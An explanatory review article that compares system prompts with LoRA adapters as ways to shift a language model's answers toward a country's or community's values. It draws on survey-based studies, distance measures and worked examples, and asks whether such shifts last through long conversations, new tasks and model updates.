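# Whether prompts or separately trained adapters can lastingly shift a language model toward a community's values

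## How prompts and adapters change a model, and what it means for a change to last

A large language model is a program that continues text. When it is asked many questions such as how important God is in life or whether divorce is ever justifiable, its answers resemble those of some populations more than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reviews earlier work that found the default answers of OpenAI's GPT models were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

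There are two common ways to shift a language model's answers toward the values of another country, a faith or some other community. One is to use a prompt, an instruction in the text the model receives. Cultural prompting tells the model to answer as a member of a named country or community. A system prompt comes before the whole conversation, and the model processes it again for every reply. The other way is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, on material from the community. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in current models, that determine what a model computes. Either method can change the next answer, but knowing how the methods work only partly tells us whether the change will still be there fifty questions later or next month.

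### Where a spread of answers comes from

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A multiple-choice question therefore yields a probability for each option. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models, with the options lettered A, B, C and so on. They recorded the probability of each letter, ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to one. If A gets 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, with the remaining half on other tokens, the model's opinion distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%. They counted refusals separately.

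Other researchers ask a model the same question many times and count its replies, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give quite different results for the same model, and much of the difference comes from how developers train it.

Developers first adjust a model's weights until it is good at predicting how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. A model with only this training is a pretrained-only model, which many papers call a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who can write many characters, since predicting what a person will say next requires some model of that person. Developers later train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights so that the assistant's replies better fit the developers' preferences. This produces an instruction-tuned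 model, the kind behind chat products. Either kind can serve as the underlying model, the one to which somebody adds a prompt or an adapter.

Instruction tuning makes a model easier to direct, but it also narrows the spread of its answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained-only models and their tuned counterparts on 59 poll questions about economic matters, sometimes asking for the answers of a particular group such as Republicans or Protestants. In one condition, the models replied in free text as individual respondents, and a second model sorted the replies into the poll's categories. Error was measured by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match. It averaged 0.25 to 0.27 for the pretrained-only models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the tuned ones. When the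 models instead had to state the group's percentages directly, the tuned versions were generally more accurate. The pretrained-only models' free-text scores were little or no better than the 0.27 they would have received for spreading answers evenly over the options. They did track differences between groups better, shrinking them to about 70% of their human size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them, which looks a lot like stereotyping.

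Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same split with OpenAI's older GPT-4o. They assigned it personas (characters or group members to speak as) and asked each persona every question 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. The pooled answers of 100 personas had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real poll results, whereas the model's estimate was within 0.22 when it was asked once to state the distribution.

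Their evidence that tuning is responsible is fairly direct. They computed the difference between a model's weights before and after the first stage of instruction tuning, then added it back in varying amounts. On simple artificial tasks, such as choosing between options with given odds, the average error rose from 0.24 with none of the difference added to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 1.25 times the difference. The pretrained-only models were also unreliable samplers, so tuning seems to worsen an existing weakness. A chat model steered toward a community may therefore settle on the community's most typical answer and lose the disagreement within it.

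### Changing the text, or changing the function

Think of the model as a function f with weights W, which turns a text into a distribution over answers. The two methods act on different parts of this expression:

- with a prompt, f(W, instruction + question)
- with an adapter, f(W + ΔW, question)

A prompt changes the model's input and leaves its weights, W, unchanged. In probability terms, it conditions the model, making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

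An adapter adds a change, ΔW, to the weights themselves, and the change then applies to every text that the model processes. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid retraining and storing whole models. Inside a model, a layer takes a list of numbers h and multiplies it by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ frozen and adds a second path beside it:

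h′ = W₀h + BAh

A and B are thin matrices, and only they change during training. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to 64, and B expands those 64 back to 4,096. Each thin matrix holds 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 weights, so the pair holds 524,288, about 3% of the number in W₀. At rank 8, the pair would hold 0.4%. *CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both ranks for adapters aimed at cultural values.

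B starts out filled with zeros, so BAh is also zero at the first step of training and the model behaves exactly as it did before. How far the model then moves from that starting point depends on the training material. Afterwards, an operator can add BA into W₀ permanently or keep B and A in a separate file to load and remove at will. People like the second option because it saves storage. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes, while an adapter for it could be as small as 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35,000.

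The contrast between text and weights is less sharp than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt is mathematically equal to that of a temporary change in the weights. Let a be what a layer of the network would receive with the prompt left out, and let δ be what the prompt adds to it. The layer then computes W(a + δ). It would compute exactly the same from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, with

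ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying this ΔW by a gives back Wδ. It is a column times a row, the same form as a LoRA update of rank one. (In a full model, with many layers and connections that skip some of them, a vector term joins the formula.) But no computer ever carries out this update. It is a way of describing the result, and since a and δ depend on the token that the model is processing, the equivalent change differs from one token to the next and is gone once the prompt is gone. LoRA's BA stays the same whatever the text.

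In at least one setting, an adapter can do something that no prompt can. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. They then tried to adapt the networks to coins from a bag that held just two kinds, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A LoRA adapter achieved the best possible predictions, but no prefix placed before the flips did, not even one made of freely trained numbers that correspond to no token. Flips in the prompt can only narrow the network's estimate toward a single bias, so they can't restrict it to two possible biases.

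This is only a suggestive analogy for a community split between devout and secular halves with few people in the middle, because the network had a single attention layer and a language model has seen far more varied material than coins. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) compares LoRA with trained prefixes and finds that, in theory, changing weights is not always more powerful. A long prefix can produce outputs that a low-rank adapter cannot, while an adapter of high enough rank, on varied enough input, can express more than a short prefix. This finding is about trained prefixes, and a paragraph of written instructions gives much less precise control.

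### Measuring the distance to a community

Judging whether a model has moved toward a community requires a record of what the community thinks. Many studies use the World Values Survey, which interviews samples of adults about topics such as religion, family and politics. Since 2017 it has asked for an effective sample of 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. According to the EUI, a university institute in Florence, the survey has completed seven waves in more than 90 countries since 1981, all with a common questionnaire, and began collecting data for an eighth in January 2024. Most recent work on language models relies on the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, for which GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. Some papers say 64 countries, probably because data for India and Uzbekistan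 were added only in the final update in April 2024, as recorded in the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

Survey options usually have an order, such as from "very important" to "not at all important", but total variation distance doesn't account for it. If everyone in a community answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" are scored as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals at every option, counting from the lowest upward. Dividing by the number of options minus one gives a score from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

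On a five-point question, 10% of a community might answer 1, 10% answer 2, 20% answer 3, 30% answer 4 and 30% answer 5. In this example, the underlying model always answers 3, but it always answers 4 when the prompt names the community.

| Option | Community, running total | Always 3, running total | Gap | Always 4, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
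| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.20 | | 1.00 |
| Sum divided by 4 | | | 0.30 | | 0.25 |

So the prompt helped a little, moving the model from 0.6 below the community's average answer of 3.6 to 0.4 above it. But its score of 0.25 is also the best that any model can get here by giving the same answer every time, since 4 is the community's middle answer. A program that picked one of the five options at random, with no information about the community, would score 0.15. It would look closer to the community than the prompted model simply because its answers are spread out.

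Czolgowski and Iyasele found a similar pattern in practice when they asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answer 10 and the rest spread widely. When Bielik, a Polish model, was told to answer as such a man, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, for a normalised distance of 0.365. A good score is also easier to get when people's answers are concentrated, which matters when studies rank countries. More than half of Chinese respondents answer 1, and two of the three models, one of them American, scored best on China. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to the shape of the answer distribution, not to any affinity with Chinese values.

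A country is also a rough stand-in for a community. The American average on the question about God is 6.7, which describes few Americans well because the most common answer is 10, with a second cluster at 1. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with 60 demographic groups within the United States, and pointed out that no single set of answers can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Faiths and diasporas also cross borders. Czolgowski and Iyasele even used Slovakia in place of Poland, because Poland is absent from the seventh wave.

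Dividing respondents into smaller groups helps only up to a point. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided three countries by sex, age and education into 72 groups and had to drop nine of them because each had fewer than ten respondents. For the smallest groups they kept, the margin of uncertainty on the distance was about 0.30 wide, as large as many of the differences a study would hope to detect. Groups that are too broad also pose a risk. Sun and colleagues argue that one set of weights, trained on groups whose values conflict, drifts toward an average that suits none of them, so their system chooses among adapters by country, religion and age.

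A survey records what members say, which may not be what the community would want from a model. A church, for example, might want a model to reflect its teaching rather than the average opinion of its congregation. Research on long conversations is even further removed from a real community's values, since it often tests fictional characters whose values were written for them in a paragraph.

### What it takes for a shift to last

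Ordinary use of a model does not change its weights. A model may seem to remember an earlier remark because the software sends the earlier text again. The software must therefore supply a prompt in every session, and it must load an adapter unless somebody has merged it into the weights. A prompt is a few lines of text and an adapter is a file, so a server can add either automatically. People who describe adapters as permanent and prompts as fleeting often mean this difference in storage. It matters less than the open question of whether the behaviour holds while the prompt or adapter is in place.

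Durability here covers five tests. In each of them a researcher measures the shift, changes one thing and measures again.

| Test | What changes | The shift fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | Many turns go by, with the prompt or adapter still in place | Answers slide back toward the underlying model's, or off in some other direction (drift) |
| New session | The conversation starts again from nothing, with the same prompt or adapter | The same questions no longer show the same shift |
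| New task | The model gives advice, writes a story or judges a text, where before it answered a survey | The community's values show up in the survey answers only |
| Contrary instructions | A user asks for a different viewpoint, or argues against the one given | The model drops the community's values on request or under pressure |
| Model update | A newer underlying model replaces the old one | The prompt or adapter no longer works, or works differently |

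The mechanics give some hints about whether each method's effects last through long conversations and contrary instructions. A system prompt makes up less of the text as a conversation grows, so its influence could weaken. An adapter's weight change, BA, stays the same size, but the adapted model still conditions on the whole conversation, and forty turns of argument from a user are also a kind of prompt. A user's objection reaches the model as text, just as a system prompt does, whereas an adapter changes the weights. But an adapter on an instruction-tuned model is added to weights that developers trained to do what users ask, so contrary instructions could still weaken its effect.

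The two methods differ most plainly when the model is updated. A written prompt can be given to any model that accepts text, although a new model may respond to it differently. An adapter consists of corrections to one particular set of weights, W₀. Genewein and colleagues note that weight tuning has to be repeated for every network, so whoever maintains an adapter needs to keep the training material.

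Measuring whether a shift lasts also requires a baseline, because few shifts are complete at the start. Santurkar and colleagues found that instructions reduce models' default leanings without removing them. In the worked example, the prompt reduced the distance from 0.30 to 0.25. If the distance is 0.28 after fifty turns, the model has kept two fifths of that reduction. The distance must be measured from the community's answers, not the model's own earlier ones, because a model that answers 4 to every question in every session is perfectly consistent but never moves closer to the community.

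## How far instructions alone move a model's answers

Most tests of cultural prompting compare a model's answers to survey questions with and without a country named in the prompt. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions, first without naming a country and then once for each of 107 countries and territories. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 covered models up to GPT-4o.

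The ten questions are those used to build the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. Tao and colleagues placed each model on the same map and measured its straight-line distance to each country.

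Their default prompt told the model it was an average human being answering a survey. The cultural prompt added that this person was born and lives in the named country. Because small wording changes can alter a model's answers, they used ten versions of each prompt ("typical person", "world citizen" and so on) for every model except GPT-3, and averaged the results.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries the model moved closer to |
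|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming a country in the prompt brought each of the three newest models closer to that country for 71 to 81% of countries, but this share doesn't show how much closer they moved. GPT-3 also moved closer to 80% of countries, yet its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35 to 39% for the GPT-4 models. Even GPT-4o ended up 1.57 from the average country, about as far as its default position is from Uruguay.

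The effect of naming a country also varied widely. Naming Jordan cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the country's people from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43, and naming Switzerland raised it from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o's default answers already resembled those of Finns, so the prompt could bring them only slightly closer but could move them much further away. A close starting point doesn't explain every failure, since naming Taiwan raised the distance from 2.40 to 3.94.

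Models that anyone can download behave in much the same way. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five of them with a shorter prompt, which stated only that the model was a citizen of the country. The average distance fell for all five, but by 56% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and only 29% for the newer Llama 4. A prompt that works on one version of a model therefore needs testing again on the next.

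### Letting software write the prompt

Eren and colleagues also tested whether better-worded instructions would move the answers further. They used DSPy, a programming library that optimises instructions. A second language model proposes new wordings, and the model under test uses each one to answer the ten questions for a set of training countries. DSPy keeps the wording that brings the answers closest to the survey. The researchers then tested the winning prompts on countries not used in the search.

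They ran four versions of this search. The last row of the table shows the most successful version, in which the larger GPT-OSS model proposed the wordings.

| Mean distance from the country | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimised prompt | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

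The optimised prompt beat the hand-written one on four of the five models, by a wide margin on Llama 4. On Llama 3.3, none of the four searches found a prompt that beat the hand-written one. The choice of model used to suggest wordings mattered a good deal. When that model had one billion weights, the results were clearly better than the hand-written prompt only on Llama 4.

Eren and colleagues held back some countries for the final test, but the search and the test used the same ten questions and the same map. The software may therefore have found wordings that suit those ten questions rather than convey a culture. They also warn that a smaller distance on the map need not mean more appropriate behaviour in a long conversation or a policy document.

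### Playing a person or predicting one

A prompt can name a country in several ways, which affect a model's answers differently. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question, in the local language. In the others, it also stated that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

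They scored each condition by how much closer it brought the model to the survey:

gain = d(plain English answer, survey) − d(prompted answer, survey)

Here d is the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and the total variation distance for the rest. A negative gain means the prompt moved the model's answers away from the country's.

| Gain over the plain English answer | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone from the country |
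|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's plain answers were about 0.34 from the survey. Asking it to predict a local person's answer closed about a fifth of that gap, and asking it to play that person closed less than a tenth. The persona prompt changed its answers by 0.193 on average, but most of that change brought them no closer to the country's survey answers. Gemini scored highest, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts and refused many of the Arabic ones.

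These gains look small beside the results on the cultural map, partly because of how they are measured. The study's 21,008 responses amount to one answer per question for each model, country and prompt, and no single answer can match a population that disagrees, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The map compares only average positions, so a model can do well on it by giving a typical answer every time.

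Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, got around this by asking models to state what percentage of a population would choose each option. They put the questions behind the map to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, for 40 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country reduced that distance by 61 to 71%, to between 0.15 and 0.24. Placing every country at the world average would give an error of about 0.40. Their map uses different units from Tao's, so only the percentage reductions are roughly comparable.

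Current models can describe a population's values quite well once they have the country's name. Answering with those values is a different task, and Jang and colleagues had already shown with GPT-4o how much the two can differ. A pollster may need only a forecast, but a community that wants an assistant to give advice from its point of view is asking for something closer to the persona prompt. The July results for personas were much weaker.

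The forecasts were also a little out of date. When Daryani and colleagues compared each one with several waves of the survey, the best-matching wave was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical forecast captured only 45 to 68% of the change. A community whose views are shifting fast would probably have to describe its current views in the prompt, since a model given only the community's name may reproduce older ones.

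Prompts shift some values far more easily than others. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 from the prediction prompt on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall. The question about the importance of God was among the most improved for every model. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated the trust Indians report and missed the unusually high trust reported in China.

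Britain, Canada and the United States gained least, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its plain answers. Finland's result fits this pattern. Models seem to roughly capture what sets a country apart from the English-speaking world, which helps with Jordan and Egypt but helps little where the differences are small.

### Whether the prompt's language matters

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) found that naming a culture in the prompt improved the match with real respondents more than switching to the local language did. The study tested ten models on 63 questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Some prompts were in the local language and asked for the view of "a human". Others asked for the view of, say, a Turkish person, either in Turkish or in English. Naming the culture in the local language worked no better than naming it in English.

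Their preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), reports a test based partly on a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions. On individualism, the average correlation between the models' scores and real national scores was 0.36 when prompts used only the local language, 0.59 when they also named a culture, and 0.78 when they named a culture in English. On indulgence, which concerns how freely people enjoy themselves, the figures were 0.02, 0.35 and 0.66. Correlations across eleven countries are rough, but the three kinds of prompt rank in the same order on both dimensions.

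Changing the language of the prompt changed the answers about as much as naming the culture did, but not reliably in the right direction. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, real countries differed, relative to the average answer, about six times as much as the models did when only the language changed, and twice as much as the models did when the prompt named a culture in English.

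Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found a problem with the usual baseline, a prompt containing only the question. Given such a prompt, models switched between answering as people and answering as machines. GPT-4 sometimes called leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining in the second case that an AI doesn't need it. In studies that use this baseline, an improvement that seems to come from naming a country may therefore come from making the model answer as a person. Wedgwood and colleagues used this baseline, but they left out questions about health and happiness, where the problem is probably worst.

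James Luther and Donald Brown reached a similar conclusion about language in two papers. In the first, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), they gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models and added up the distances from China's published scores. On average, prompting in Chinese cut the total by 15%, naming China in an English prompt cut it by 30%, and doing both cut it by 22%. But GPT-4.1 came closest to China's scores when they asked in Chinese and named no country.

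Luther and Brown's second paper, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), tested eight models on six countries with English prompts. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the total distance between model and country for seven of the models. The distance fell by 6% for GPT-4, 4% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for GPT-5, so the improvement didn't grow steadily from one version to the next. For Llama 3.1, it rose by 27%. Across all the models, the distance fell by 22% for India and 19% for Japan, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When the prompt named France, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France.

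These distances are less solid than they look, because of the way that Hofstede's scores work. The formula for individualism is

35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4, and so on. C is a constant that each researcher chooses, and the constants behind the published national scores are unknown. Luther and Brown chose theirs to centre the models' scores on 50. As *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) explains in reviewing such studies, this leaves the distance between a model and a country undetermined.

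The constant C can determine even whether a prompt moves a model's score toward a country's published score or away from it. Suppose the country's score is 60 and, when C is 0, a prompt raises the model's score from 30 to 50. The distance between the model and the country falls from 30 to 10. If C is 30, the same answers give scores of 60 and 80, so the distance rises from 0 to 20.

When no country is named, the two papers give opposite results for which model is closer to the United States. DeepSeek-V3 is closer than DeepSeek-V3.1 in the first (68.5 against 76.3) but much further away in the second (97.1 against 52.1). The constants may not be the only reason, because the papers also used different numbers of responses. Still, the findings about Iran and France are weak evidence that prompting backfires for those countries. The correlations in the ten-model study don't have this flaw, because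 adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

### From choosing an answer to writing one

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests for advice, which are closer to how people use chatbots than questionnaires are. The test covers 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a project plan with several errors, and the model has to advise on how to give feedback. According to the Cultural Atlas, the online reference behind the test, people in Thailand generally avoid direct criticism, so good advice would be to point out the errors indirectly.

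The study tested three models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5) with 8 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model chose between two options in one version of the test and wrote open-ended advice in the other. Two other models judged whether the advice fit the local norm, and agreed with human raters about 86% of the time.

When the prompt named the country, the models chose the fitting option in 76 to 87% of situations but gave fitting advice in only 58 to 75%. Multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores 50%, evidently overstate how well a model does. But naming the country affected the advice more than the multiple-choice answers, raising the share of advice that fitted from 44 to 58% for Llama, from 40 to 63% for Gemma and from 52 to 75% for Qwen.

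For 3,495 of the situations, Arif and colleagues also had a sentence stating the value at stake, such as, in the Thai example, that avoiding harm or offence to others is important. Adding this sentence to the country's name raised the share of fitting advice by another 8 to 13 points, to 76% for Llama, 78% for Gemma and 89% for Qwen. Giving the value alone did no better overall than giving the country alone. Arif and colleagues suggest that the country points the model to the right culture and the value to the relevant aspect of the situation.

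When the prompt stated the local norm, the advice fitted in 93 to 96% of cases, but stating the norm comes close to supplying the answer. The result for values is more useful to a community, which can write down its values in advance but can't foresee every situation. However, the researchers matched the value to each situation. A standing prompt that lists all of a community's values might help less, because the model would have to pick out the ones that matter in each situation.

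### Why a prompt can miss

The simplest reason is that the model hasn't learned enough about the community. Naming a country can only bring out what the model learned in training. Even after Arif and colleagues trained their three models on thousands of these situations, the models' free-form advice fit local norms in fewer than 79% of cases when the prompt named only the country. The researchers concluded that the models were still limited by their knowledge of those norms. A prompt can fill such gaps only if somebody writes the missing facts into it.

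A model may also have the relevant knowledge but not use it. When no country was named, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points, so much of the knowledge must have been there already. The models' internal activity supports this, since adding "United States" to a prompt changed it less than adding any other country did, as if the United States were already the default. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call the difference in performance with and without stated context the "explicit-implicit localization gap".

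Arif and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked knowledge of a norm or had it but didn't use it. They named the country in the prompt but added a false norm, for instance that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. Llama still gave the right advice in only 26% of the situations it had previously got right, and Gemma in only 18%. The researchers then intervened inside the models to stop the answer from drawing on the words of the false norm. The right advice returned in 89% of those situations for Llama and 86% for Gemma, which shows that the models contained the real norm but the prompt had overridden it.

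A mistake in a prompt about a community's norms is likely to carry over into the model's answers. When the prompt attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, all three models gave fitting advice less than 8% of the time.

Prompting a model to answer from a national perspective can also produce stereotypes. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini about an ideal job from the perspective of a Dutch person, it described running bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". A survey score can miss this failure because a caricature and a sensible answer may both correspond to the same option.

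Members of the community are better placed to notice. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026), 19 people from five African communities judged 199 short illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The communities were the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and speakers of Xichangana in Mozambique. Seven models wrote the stories from prompts containing personas with 28 linked details, including religion, region, age and gender. Researchers from the communities had checked the personas first.

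The judges marked the words and parts of images that had influenced them. They judged that 86% of the marked text passages and 74% of the marked image parts fitted their community. But a few wrong details could spoil a story. In one, an AmaXhosa character ate *umxhentso*, which is a dance. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa judges all found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean staple, in stories about their own communities.

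Some mistakes were subtler. A Mozambican judge objected to a patient wearing a hat at a medical appointment, which is disrespectful there, and another noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Other stories were free of mistakes but lacked local detail. One AmaXhosa judge said a person from any culture could have told the story.

Ochieng and colleagues didn't collect stories written without a persona, so we can't tell from their study how far the prompts moved the models. But a detailed prompt can still produce poor results. The community's own judges gave the Xichangana stories an average score of only 24.5 out of 100.

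Five AI models scored the same Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than human raters did. For the Luo stories, the AI and human scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89. Researchers who use AI judges to measure cultural fit therefore need to check them against human ratings for each community. Arif and colleagues compared theirs with human raters, but on only 105 ratings in total for a test that covers 75 countries.

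### What prompting offers, and what these tests leave out

Despite these failures, prompting has strong practical advantages. It costs almost nothing to try, and it works on models whose makers keep the weights private, including most of the models people use. Tao and colleagues recommend it partly because few organisations can afford to retrain a model. The elders of a congregation could also read a page of instructions, argue about a sentence and change it the same afternoon, whereas they could learn nothing from reading a file of adapter weights. If the prompt does harm, as it did for Finland, somebody can delete it.

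Models built for a region don't necessarily do better than general ones either. Wedgwood and colleagues compared their four general models with Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. With the prediction prompt, none of the three did as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini in its own language. Jais moved slightly away from the Arab countries' answers, while all four general models moved closer. However, the Arabic and Russian models have only 8 billion weights each, and their small size may explain much of the result.

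How far a prompt moves a model's answers toward a population's depends heavily on what the researchers asked for. Prompts removed 61 to 71% of the distance when the newest models stated a population's percentages, 29 to 56% when the downloadable models answered as citizens, and 6 to 16% when Wedgwood and colleagues had models play a local person and compared single answers with whole distributions. None of the studies found that naming a country closes the gap. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, a 2026 paper that reviews earlier work, also describes the shift as only partial.

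A shifted answer may also reflect compliance with the prompt rather than any stable internal values, as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Compliance may be enough for a community that only wants suitable answers, provided it extends beyond the survey. Tao and colleagues caution against assuming that it does, because the correlation between people's answers to values surveys and their behavior may not hold for language models.

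The surveys offer some evidence that a prompt has a consistent effect across repeated runs. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran every prompt 12 times under slightly different settings, and on average 87% of the replies to a question matched the most common one. They started a new conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. This is sensible in a survey, but it means the prompt was always only a few lines away from the question, with no long exchange in between and no user arguing back.

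## Whether training on survey answers gets closer than prompting

Training can teach a model new things about a community, and survey answers are convenient for this because they are easy to score. Researchers train the model on some of a survey's answers and test it on others. Some hold back whole questions, some hold back demographic groups, and some hold back only individual respondents. Holding back questions is the hardest test because the model never sees how anybody answered them.

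### Training on everything except religion

Czolgowski and Iyasele held back the question about the importance of God. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They asked each model the question 100 times for each of their 63 American, Slovak and Chinese groups, with a prompt describing the group.
2. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real group's, and picked the five groups that each model matched worst, ranking them by the lower end of the margin of uncertainty.
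3. They collected those five groups' answers to other survey questions, on subjects such as politics, economics and family values, and left out everything about religion. Each training pair joined a prompt describing the group to the group's most common answer.
4. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on these pairs.
5. They loaded the adapter and put the question about God to the model again for all 63 groups.

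They did this for two models, Bielik (11 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (4 billion). Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American and yielded 1,180 training pairs. Qwen's five were all groups of Chinese men and yielded 1,003 pairs. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Average change in distance (a minus sign means closer) | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese groups |
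|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik's answers moved closer to those of all five American groups. For men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, the distance fell from 0.365 to 0.289. No training pair concerned religion, so Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter learned cultural patterns that carry over from one topic to another.

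The Qwen result weakens this conclusion. Bielik's adapter raised the model's ratings of God's importance, which fits how Americans answer. Qwen's adapter seems to have raised them too, although it was trained on answers from China, a secular country. For four of the five Chinese groups, the model's answers ended up further from the real ones, and for the fifth the gap hardly changed. If ratings rise whichever country supplies the training answers, the adapters may have learned something about survey scales and little about Americans or Chinese people. Training an adapter on shuffled answers would help to settle this.

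Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest several other reasons for Qwen's failure. It is a smaller model, it had fewer training pairs and it started further from the target. Its developers' training may also have steered it away from calling God unimportant. With only two models, they can't separate these explanations. The worsening was also not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

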